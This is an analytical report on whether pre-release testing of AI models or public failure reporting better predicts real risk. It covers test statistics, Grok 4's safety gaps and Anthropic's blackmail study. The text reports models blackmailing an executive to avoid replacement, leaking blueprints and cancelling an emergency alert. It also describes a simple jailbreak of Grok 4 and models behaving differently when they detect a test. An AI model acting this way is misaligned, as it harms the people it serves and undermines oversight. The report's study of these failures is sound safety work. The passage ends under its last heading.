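# Does Testing AI Before Release or Reporting Its Failures Better Predict Real Risk?

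## What is being compared, and what does it mean to predict risk?

Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour before its developer releases it. Public failure reporting means telling the public when a model has gone wrong, in a test or in real use. Some people argue that untested models are the ones to fear. Others reply that when researchers publish failures they provoked in tests, they alarm the public about behaviour that does not occur in use. Most of the models in question are large language models, which produce text and can act on computers as "agents" when connected to tools such as a browser or a command line.

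The dispute is harder to settle than it looks, partly because the two practices overlap and partly because "predict" covers several different jobs.

### Testing before release

A test of ability measures what a model can do when the tester tries to get the most out of it. Chan gives the example of whether a model can give useful instructions for building a weapon, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research institute GovAI. A test of behaviour measures what the model tends to do, such as favouring one sex when rating job applications. Risk depends on both, since a model that could help with a cyberattack but nearly always refuses is less dangerous than one that complies. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend testing for both in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors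 from 13 countries. They add that current tests cannot rule out any given harmful ability or behaviour.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three ways to assess abilities that a criminal or terrorist might exploit. Automated tests give the model a fixed set of questions. LAB-Bench, for instance, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biology papers, figures and DNA sequences. These tests are easy to repeat but bear little resemblance to the back-and-forth of real misuse. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the adversary and look for weaknesses. Human uplift trials compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

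A stress test is a scenario that researchers build to make bad behaviour likely. It need not resemble anything a user would do, just as the load an engineer uses to break a beam need not resemble traffic.

External red teams have less reason to go easy on a model than the developer's own teams do. However, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they often get limited access and information, and little time. At the lowest of the paper's three access levels, evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs. The team's makeup and the number of rounds of attack also matter, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence. A red team that finds nothing has therefore not shown that the risk is low.

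Developers publish some of this in a system card, a document describing how they tested a model and what they found. Anthropic's card for Claude 2 is a fairly typical example. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research arm of a security firm, reports that Anthropic tried 328 harmful prompts and that four of them drew a response worse than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of bad responses out of the 1,640. That number would be closer to what users would experience, because they receive individual responses.

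### Two kinds of failure report

The four bad prompts in the Claude 2 card are published test failures, meaning bad behaviour that a developer or researcher provoked in a test and then made public. An incident report describes a failure that reached people or systems outside a test. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes a related distinction between incidents, which are actual harms, and hazards, which are potential ones. Under those definitions, a near miss, which could have done harm but did not, is a hazard. In this report, an account of a near miss that happened outside a test still counts as an incident report.

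News coverage often conflates testing with reporting, but a published test failure is a product of testing. Charges of alarmism are aimed mainly at these published test failures, above all at the study in which Anthropic's researchers got models to blackmail an executive at an invented company. An incident report can be criticized because the event may be rare or the account garbled, but hardly because such things don't happen outside the laboratory. Whether the blackmail study is classed as testing or reporting therefore determines which of the two looks alarmist and which looks sober.

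A failure can be tested for or not, and disclosed or not, which gives four combinations. The Claude 2 example below is real and the other three are invented.

| | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested before release** | Anthropic's card for Claude 2 reports that four prompts out of 328 drew a harmful response | A developer finds in a test that its model gives away private data, and keeps the result in its own files |
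| **Not tested before release** | A small firm releases a model with no safety tests, and a newspaper reports the dangerous medical advice it gave a user | A company sets an untested model to work on its accounts, the model deletes records, and nobody outside hears of it |

The rows apply to failures more than to models, because a developer may test a model thoroughly for one failure and not at all for another, or test for a failure and still miss it. Bengio and colleagues write that in April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-4o reportedly missed a degree of flattery that led the model to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

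The cases in the right-hand column are hard to study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of what developers learn from internal evaluations stays undisclosed, and failures that were neither tested for nor reported leave even less evidence. Anyone comparing the two practices has to work from the left-hand column and guess at the rest.

### Four things a source can predict

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines it in almost the same way. As a working rule, one can multiply the two, so a daily failure that wastes ten minutes of a user's time may matter less than a failure that happens once a year but could kill someone. The relevant probability here is the probability in use, which depends on what share of all use each kind of situation makes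 up and how likely the model is to fail in it. Multiplying these two numbers for each kind of situation and adding the products gives the failure rate in use.

A stress test measures how often a model fails in one situation, but not how often that situation comes up in use. If a model misbehaves in 80% of runs of a contrived scenario, and something like that scenario comes up in one in ten million real conversations, the rate of misbehavior in use from that source is eight in a hundred million. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so neither refutes the other. Risk also depends on severity, since a case of blackmail is more serious than a typing error. Deployment simulation, in which a developer re-runs real past conversations with an unreleased model, is an attempt to test situations at their real frequency from the start.

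A test or a failure report can help predict risk in at least four ways. It can show that a failure is possible, estimate how often it will occur, show which of two models is worse, or reveal what new kind of failure is coming. A method that does one of these well may not do the others well.

It is easiest to establish that a failure is possible. One example that other people can reproduce is enough, wherever it was found, but no number of runs without the failure can prove that it is impossible. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the worst behaviour that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst that the model could do.

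Estimating how often failures occur requires much more information. The evaluator needs a count of failures, a count of trials, and trials that resemble real use, but test trials often don't. Kaur compared two well-known public sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots. On two different measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This comparison is limited because the test prompts imitate attackers, while the real queries came from ordinary users. There is no large public collection of genuine attacks to compare the test prompts with.

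A test can rank two models correctly despite errors that make its estimates of how often they fail unreliable. If it exaggerates both models' failure rates threefold, the worse model still comes out worse. But it may distort one model's rate more than the other's, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when the share of attacks that succeed measures a system's safety at all. Ranking also takes many trials. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts without a failure are enough to make a failure rate of 1% or more implausible, whereas a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%.

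Reports from use have their most obvious advantage in finding new kinds of failure, because testers mostly look for what they have already thought of. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, give an example from medicine, where an American database of adverse events helped doctors discover that COVID-19 vaccines could cause inflammation of the heart muscle, chiefly in young males. For chatbots, Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, in which talk of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream media reported on it. Those posts were a kind of warning, but they could not show what share of users had the problem.

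A forecast's predictive validity is how well it matches what later happens. Chan proposes measuring something close to this before release by showing evaluators one set of test results, having them predict the results of a different set, and scoring their predictions. Evaluators who predict these results badly probably do not know how the model will behave in the world either.

### Base rates, false alarms and misses

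The two possible errors in predicting failures are false alarms, which are warnings of a failure that isn't there, and misses, which are failures that occur without a warning. The share of warnings that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of cases in which the failure is present.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on using language models to probe computer systems for weaknesses, gives an example from red-teaming. Many test kits score answers with a program that looks for tell-tale phrases. Such a program catches roughly 90% of successful attacks, but it also flags about 30% of harmless answers, such as a refusal that quotes the forbidden phrase. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the program flags 45 of them, along with 285 of the 950 harmless answers. Only 45 of its 330 alarms, or about one in seven, are genuine. A developer who published all 330 as failures would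 overstate the number of successful attacks without being dishonest.

Reports from use can also err in both ways. People may blame the model for a fault that lay elsewhere, or they may not report a real one. *Missing data as data* gives an example from crime statistics. If 99% of a city's residents respond and none reports a burglary, the city probably has few burglaries, but the same result is much weaker evidence if only 10% respond. The equivalent for AI is the reporting rate, the share of actual incidents that enter a public record.

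Chan suggests that underestimating what a dangerous model can do may be worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate allows the model to be released. He adds that a regulator who punished only underestimates would encourage developers to exaggerate what their models can do.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose that testers run a model n times and it never fails. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. Let p be the chance of failure in each trial, and let the trials be independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect another. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean run leaves reasonably plausible, set that chance to 5%:

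(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/n on the true failure rate when n tests produce no failures. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983.

After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or one failure in about 333 uses. After 100,000, it is 0.003%, or one in about 33,000. The true rate may be far lower or zero. But a service that handles ten million conversations a day could have up to 30,000 failures daily under the first bound and up to 300 under the second.

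Even these ceilings are optimistic, because they hold only if the trials resemble real use and the scoring catches every failure. The first condition fails if a model recognises a test and behaves better in it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The ceilings also assume that the trials are independent, which is doubtful because test authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that resists one version will probably resist the others. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, and the test then provides only as much information as about 29% as many independent prompts. On that rough correction, 1,000 trials without a failure count as about 290, and the ceiling rises from 0.3% to about 1%.

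Kaur compares a clean test, one that finds no failures, with a single published failure. The comparison uses a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and two rival guesses about a model's failure rate, one twice the other. If the guesses are 1% and 0.5%, a clean test favours the lower by about 14 to 1. A single failure also favours the lower, since more than one would be expected at either rate. If the guesses are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, a clean test shifts the odds by less than 3%, while one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher. An ordinary clean test is therefore strong evidence about common failures but close to worthless for rare ones, where a single observed failure is more informative. Most of the fear about catastrophic harm concerns rare failures.

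Incident reports don't provide n, the total number of uses, because nobody counts the uses in which nothing went wrong. Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance against estimating a side effect's frequency from the number of reports when it came to light only through reports from doctors and patients. Instead, the drug's safety staff apply the rule of three to the number of patients in the trials in which the effect never appeared. This gives an upper limit on the frequency of the harm identified in the reports, though the limit is sometimes well above the true figure.

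## Is an untested model more dangerous than one with published failures?

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it published no system card, and safety researchers at rival firms objected publicly. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, complained that xAI had given no information about any safety tests and that it was unclear whether the company had done any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified* that Marks acknowledged problems at Google and OpenAI, but argued that both companies at least tried to assess their models before release and document the results.

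Both men worked for xAI's competitors, as Barak acknowledged. Neither set out a formal argument, but the view that untested models are the ones to fear usually rests on three premises:

1. People who look hard at a current model find failures, so a list of published failures mostly shows that somebody looked.
2. If nobody has looked, the lack of known failures is no evidence that the model is safe.
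3. If the press and public blame the developers who publish failures and leave the others alone, developers learn that it pays not to look, or not to tell.

There is good evidence that people who look for failures find them. Nolan (2025) mentions in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Anthropic's blackmail study found similar behaviour in Anthropic's models and in leading models from OpenAI, Google and others. A reader who knew only that Anthropic had published the result might have thought the fault was unique to Anthropic's models. The premise about blame is plausible, but it concerns how developers will behave in future and could be true even if every untested model on the market today were harmless.

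The absence of published failures doesn't show that an untested model is safe, but lacking evidence of safety is different from having evidence of danger. To say that an untested model is more dangerous than one with known failures, we need at least a rough idea of how likely a model is to be dangerous before anyone tests it, and of how good the test is.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose 20% of new models have a serious flaw, and a test flags 80% of the flawed models but also 30% of the sound ones. If developers test 1,000 models, the results are as follows.

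| | Flawed | Sound | Total | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 160 | 240 | 400 | 40% |
| **Passed** | 40 | 560 | 600 | about 7% |
| **All tested models** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

The same answer for a flagged model comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a flaw once the test result is known:

P(flaw | flag) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 40%

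An untested model from the same population still has a 20% chance of being flawed. That is about three times the chance for a model that passed the test, but only half the chance for a model that the test flagged. If a developer publishes a failure and then releases the model unchanged, the untested model is probably safer, so untested models aren't always more dangerous than models with published failures.

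The bottom row of the table shows that, on average, 20% of tested models are flawed, the same share as untested models. This is because the test sorts the models without changing them. Testing lowers risk only if somebody repairs the flagged models or holds them back.

If a repair removes three quarters of the risk, the flagged model's risk falls from 40% to 10%, half that of the untested model, and the average across all tested models, repaired and passed, falls to 8%. If the repair removes only a quarter of the risk, the flagged model's risk is 30%, one and a half times that of the untested model, and the average is 16%. A repair that removes half the risk makes the flagged model as risky as the untested one. If developers instead withhold every flagged model, about 7% of released models are flawed, but the developers also withhold 240 sound models.

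Someone reading about a failure in a system card therefore needs to know what the developer did next. The failure alone is evidence that the model is dangerous, but if the developer fixed it well, the failure and the fix together are evidence that the model is safer than one nobody knows anything about.

The example also assumes that tested and untested models come from the same population, which probably understates the risk of the untested ones. A developer that skips tests may well be careless in other ways too, in which case more than 20% of its models would be flawed. A developer may also have tested a model and withheld a bad result. Suppose that developers test half of the 1,000 models and publish only the passes. The public then has no results for 700 models, of which 500 are untested and 200 failed. Of those 700, 180 (about 26%) are flawed. If outsiders know that developers hide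 bad results, the lack of a published result is mild evidence of danger, which is a somewhat stronger claim than the second premise makes.

### Proposals for compulsory testing

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wants the law to require transparent, independent tests of AI models before release. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, he recalls asking for "preflight testing" of widely used models in testimony to the US Senate in 2023, and naming it as his most urgent suggestion when a senator asked for one. He suggests the tests might follow the pattern of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which weighs a drug's benefits against its harms before doctors may prescribe it. The comparison matters because the FDA can keep a drug that fails off the market, rather than let it go on sale with a published list of its failures.

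In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something milder in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He described a standards body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American brokerage industry pays for and the government oversees. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model above them would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved effective, these models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States.

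The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk domains, along with signs of deception and attempts to evade safety measures. Hassabis suggests updating them perhaps every quarter. He also wants the body to eventually write secret tests, so that developers cannot tune their models to known questions. One reader of Marcus's post had already argued that developers would train models to recognise public tests, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests, but that secret tests would require the public to trust the examiners.

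Hassabis told the Los Angeles Times that concern over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded him to publish (*DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, 2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he hoped to have the watchdog at work before the end of the year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would go further and wants a government agency that could block releases from the day it starts work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration.

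In the worked example, these plans differ mainly in what happens to the flagged 40%. During Hassabis's voluntary stage, examiners could find a flaw, but any reduction in risk would depend on whether the developer chose to repair it. Amodei's agency, or Hassabis's body in its later stage, could keep the flagged models off the market. Either body would also sometimes delay a sound model, which is one reason to want evidence that the tests work before they become binding. Hassabis's plan calls for that evidence first, but it exempts models below the frontier, so those could stay untested.

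Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. In September, the White House and six technology companies reached a voluntary accord. The signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Members of Congress have introduced bills to require evaluations before deployment, but Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey from November 2026, notes that none has become law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but Marcus's main demand, an independent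 test that a model must pass, remains a proposal.

### Grok

Grok's best-known failure came before the model that lacked a system card. This is one reason Grok, the usual example of what goes wrong when a developer neglects safety testing, is not a clear-cut one.

On July 8, 2025, the Grok account on the social network X, running a version earlier than Grok 4, began praising Hitler, posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an update made the night before, which had restored some old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. The instructions included a line describing Grok as not afraid to offend people who were politically correct, and others directing it to match the tone of the post it was answering and reply like a human. According to xAI, Grok then echoed any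 extremism already in a thread.

If that account is right, a test before release would probably have missed the problem, because the instructions changed afterwards. xAI would have had to test each change to them as well. But Elon Musk, the company's owner, gave a different explanation in a July 12 post, reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). He wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the instructions, but that "too much garbage" was coming in from the underlying model. Willison (2025) relays a similar argument from the programmer Ian Bicking, who says that nobody can push other companies' models into Nazism with a small change of instructions, so Grok must already have had the weakness. A stress test with a range of provocative instructions might have exposed it.

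xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the outburst. In an hour-long demonstration Musk's team praised the model's intelligence and did not mention what had happened, as Axios noted in *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025). There was no system card, although xAI had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to be open about how it assessed its models' risks. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it was false that the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results. Strictly, then, Grok 4 was a model with undisclosed tests, and "untested" claims more than outsiders could know.

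An anonymous tester soon supplied some of the missing information. On July 10 and 11, the tester asked Grok 4 for instructions on making nerve agents and fentanyl and growing plague bacteria, and, in thinly veiled terms, for a method of suicide. The most complex attempt involved telling Grok to ignore extraneous instructions and claiming, without much conviction, that the request was for educational purposes. Grok often labeled the request dangerous in its reasoning and then answered it in detail. Within days xAI added keyword filters, but the tester reported that all the methods already described still worked.

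These examples don't give a failure rate, but they show that a stranger could find the failure in two days with plain questions. A developer looking for it before release should have found it too. Hendrycks's statement is compatible with this, because a company can test conscientiously whether its model has the information needed to make a nerve agent and never test whether the model would give that information to people.

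xAI published a risk framework and a model card on August 20, six weeks after the launch. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a test with thousands of harmful requests in six languages, and gives the share that Grok answered as 0.00. With standard tricks for getting round safeguards added to the requests, the share was at most 0.01. xAI credited much of this to a refusal policy that it had put into the model's standing instructions. The same card gives a rate of 0.14 on AgentHarm, a test in which the model works through malicious tasks using tools.

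Later evidence cast doubt on the near-zero figures. About a week after the card appeared, an outside analyst found that Grok 4 would still answer a direct request for a procedure to make sarin, a nerve agent, though it refused a week later. Then in November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed that the refusal results in earlier cards had covered only the English prompts, because of an error in the settings. In the corrected test, with all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests when it reasoned before replying and 5% when it did not. xAI points out that the new figures are not directly comparable with the old ones. Still, a reader of the August card would have believed that Grok 4 refused nearly all harmful requests in Arabic and Russian, when nobody had reported a valid result for either language.

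xAI's framework also shows how a developer can test a model without letting the result decide anything. In it the company set a limit for release: a model must lie less than half the time on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when nobody is pressing it. Grok 4 had a rate of 0.43. The week after publishing the framework, xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of about 0.72. The company argued that the model was for programming, had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4 and so posed little risk. That may be true, and MASK is a doubtful measure of serious danger anyway. But the model had failed the company's own test and the company released it. In the worked example this is the flagged model with no repair.

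In early 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, which caused a public scandal for xAI. The company was already publishing some test results in model cards, but the cards seem not to have covered this kind of failure. The Grok 4.1 card lists child sexual abuse material among the content that xAI's input filters should block, but it gives error rates only for the biology and chemistry filters and reports no tests of image generation. xAI may have tested its image tools separately without publishing the results, so we can't tell from the card whether the company missed the danger or saw it and went ahead.

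The later cards changed slowly. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, reused the refusal test from the Grok 4 card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published in July under the company's new name, has sections on child safety and self-harm. In August the company corrected its self-harm and MASK results five days after publishing xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). Such corrections support the case for disclosure even when the first numbers are wrong, because outsiders can hold a company to a figure only if it has published one.

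The Grok case supports the second premise well, because for six weeks xAI's silence hid a failure that an outsider could find in an afternoon or two. The case gives much less support to the idea that publishing test results makes a model safe.

### GPT-5.4 Pro

GPT-5.4 Pro is a useful comparison because OpenAI generally tests and publishes more than xAI. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, Thinking and Pro, but the system card covered only Thinking. Two outside researchers then argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research, and that, as far as they could find, OpenAI had released it without any safety tests.

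They had noticed the gap by accident. While evaluating another company's model, they mistakenly spent $6,000 running the biology test LAB-Bench on the previous Pro version, GPT-5.2 Pro, instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did considerably better than they expected. On the questions about scientific figures, it scored about 78%, roughly level with a rival model that came out two months later and could use tools. When they looked for OpenAI's own safety results to compare with theirs, they found none for Pro.

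The researchers soon corrected their post after readers pointed out that Pro is probably the same model as Thinking, with extra machinery that runs several lines of reasoning and picks the best answer. OpenAI had said the same about an earlier Pro version, o3-pro, and referred readers to the card for the ordinary o3. Others had already complained about missing Pro cards. The researchers accepted both points but still recommended that outsiders test such systems quickly after release, because what a user can do depends on the whole system.

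OpenAI's practice gives them some support. In the GPT-5 system card, the company described its results for the Thinking version as strong proxies for Pro and did not rerun the safety evaluations, except in biology. It tested Pro there because the extra computation could raise scores and the model was already close to the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did the same privately for GPT-5.4 Pro.

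The two researchers thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI filters requests about biological, chemical and similar weapons. They reported no harm from the release, but this is weak evidence of safety because anyone who got useful help with a weapon would have strong reason to hide it. Still, there is no sign that the missing tests hurt anybody.

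In the worked example, an untested model has a 20% risk only if nothing else is known about it. If a close relative has passed a test, the untested model's risk should be nearer to the 7% of a model that passed, though a little higher, because its extra machinery might have added an ability that the test would have caught. Outsiders had no such relative to go by with Grok 4, so calling both models "untested" obscures the difference between this model's missing appendix and Grok 4's missing report.

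### Do developers that disclose more tests have fewer incidents?

Two cases cannot show which kind of model is more dangerous on average. It would help to compare how much each developer tests and publishes with how often its models do harm, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, ranks companies on their safety practices. Nolan reports that its summer 2025 edition credited OpenAI and Anthropic with better transparency but found that no major company was dealing adequately with the risks. The index grades what companies do and disclose, but does not count the harm their models cause.

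Even with complete data on both kinds of model, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because developers that test more also differ in other ways that affect incidents (confounders). For example, OpenAI tests heavily and also filters dangerous requests. If its models rarely help anyone with a weapon, the filters may be the reason, and a developer that copied the tests without the filters might see no benefit.

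Other confounders make careful developers look worse. A large company has more users, so it has more chances for something to go wrong, and journalists watch it more closely. In an invented example, developer A tests thoroughly, and its model fails half as often per conversation as developer B's. But A has ten times as many conversations, and its failures are twice as likely to reach a public record. A will have 0.5 × 10 × 2 = 10 times as many recorded incidents as B. Counting incidents would make A look more dangerous, although its users face half the risk per conversation.

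Dividing the number of incidents by the number of conversations would remove part of this error, but developers seldom publish conversation counts in a form that matches the incidents. The difference in reporting rates would remain even after dividing.

Developers also test hardest where they already expect trouble. OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro extra biology tests because the model was close to a danger threshold. A comparison of heavily and lightly tested models might therefore find more harm among the heavily tested ones, just as patients who have had many scans tend to be sicker than those who have had none. Medical researchers call this confounding by indication. It would make testing look useless or even harmful because developers had tested the riskier models more.

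Developers that test heavily have still had serious incidents, including the 2026 break-ins by AI agents at companies that were not part of the tests. Thorough testing is therefore not enough to prevent harm, but we can't tell from these incidents how much harm the same developers would have caused with less testing.

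## Did the blackmail study warn of something that does not happen in use?

Anthropic has published two blackmail tests, which news reports often treat as one. The first, in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, covered only that model. In a simulated office, the model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to stop a planned shutdown, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (2025). It did so in 84% of runs when its replacement shared its values, according to Green in *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral*. A month later, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a larger study of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Critics of "the blackmail study" usually mean the June study, which is the source of the much-quoted 96% figure.

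### The set-up and the results

In the main experiment, each model played Alex, an AI agent that oversaw email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. Alex could read the company's email and send messages without approval. Its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. From the email, Alex could learn that the company was adopting a more global outlook and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, would replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shared this outlook. It could also learn that Kyle was having an affair.

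The researchers then ruled out Alex's other ways of resisting. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody could reach the chief executive or the board in time, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Alex could still accept its replacement, but blackmail looked like the only way to protect its goal. Anthropic explains that forcing this choice made it easier to compare models. The researchers did not instruct any model to blackmail anyone.

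The researchers also ran a version with no assigned goal, in which the replacement system had the same priorities as Alex. These are the blackmail rates for nine of the 16 models, with 100 runs per model in each version.

| Model | Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
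| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed Kyle. If each model also had 100 of these control runs, any one model's true blackmail rate under these conditions could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three.

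In another scenario, the models could leak a military contractor's blueprints to a rival firm. All 16 did so, at rates from 4% to 100%. In a third scenario, which Anthropic calls extremely contrived, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Nine of the ten models in the published results cancelled it in some runs.

The researchers also told Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. In 500 runs, it classified the situation as real 21.4% of the time and as a test 64.8% of the time, and gave no definite answer in the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it had classified as real and 6.5% of those it had classified as a test. This counts against the idea that the model was merely producing the dramatic behaviour its examiners wanted. But the researchers did not assign the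 labels at random. Whatever led the model to classify a run as real may also have led it towards blackmail, and Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. So the gap doesn't show that the rate in actual use would be 55%, or even that it would be higher than in the test.

Anthropic's researchers raised several of the critics' later objections in their own post. They acknowledged that real workplaces offer more options than failure or harm, and that the prompts put the important facts so close together that this might have pushed a model to use them, like the gun in a Chekhov play. They knew of no case of a model blackmailing someone in real use, did not expect these scenarios to be common, and wrote that nothing in their results suggested that models blackmail people spontaneously.

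### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who was then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, attacked the study on television in April 2026. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* reports that he said the researchers had to revise the prompt more than 200 times to get the "headline-grabbing result" they wanted. He argued that they had made blackmail "really the only logical result", so the model was following instructions, not scheming. He added that a year had passed with no examples in real-world use.

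Together, these points make a serious argument that the public got a frightening number about a situation that does not arise. Rewriting a scenario until a model misbehaves shows what a determined researcher can make the model do, which may have little bearing on what an ordinary employer will see. On this view, if the behaviour were a real danger, at least one case should have appeared during a year in which companies gave AI agents more and more access to their files and mailboxes.

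Sacks also distrusts Anthropic's motives. In October 2025 he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture here means an established company promoting rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

His charge that the researchers wanted headlines has some support from inside the company. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to make the risk feel real to people who had never thought about it. This aim probably helps explain why the researchers chose blackmail and an affair over a duller form of disobedience. A team with this aim is likely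 to show its most vivid scenario rather than its most typical one, though that doesn't make the measured rates wrong.

### The comparison with talking apes

A group at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had made a more careful version of the case in July 2025. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers then believed that chimpanzees and a gorilla were close to mastering language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped so too, until he recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

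The group sees the same weaknesses in much of the scheming literature: reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory, and language that attributes human motives to models. As an example, it imagines researchers telling a model to recommend one dessert while also letting it learn that another is better. The model might waver between the two, and nobody would see that as a threat to humanity. The group argues that some shutdown experiments have much the same structure and sound menacing mainly because of their cover story.

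In discussing the blackmail study, Summerfield and colleagues accept that models can produce harmful behaviour, but object that the result is weak evidence of how inclined models are to do so or how often it will happen in the world, because nobody knows whether a less contrived scenario would have the same effect. A model that plays a harmful role convincingly in a test may be harmless outside it. The group does not dismiss the possibility of scheming, and says it wants better methods because the risk deserves to be taken seriously.

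Some of these complaints don't apply well to the blackmail study, and the group says that not all of them apply to every paper. Anthropic ran control conditions, counted the outcomes and released its code. The group also asks researchers to show that a behaviour recurs, because a single instance may be a mistake, as when a tennis player misjudges one line call. The study meets that standard within its scenario, with 96 cases of blackmail in 100 runs. The complaint about how often the behaviour occurs outside the test does apply.

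### What survives the criticism

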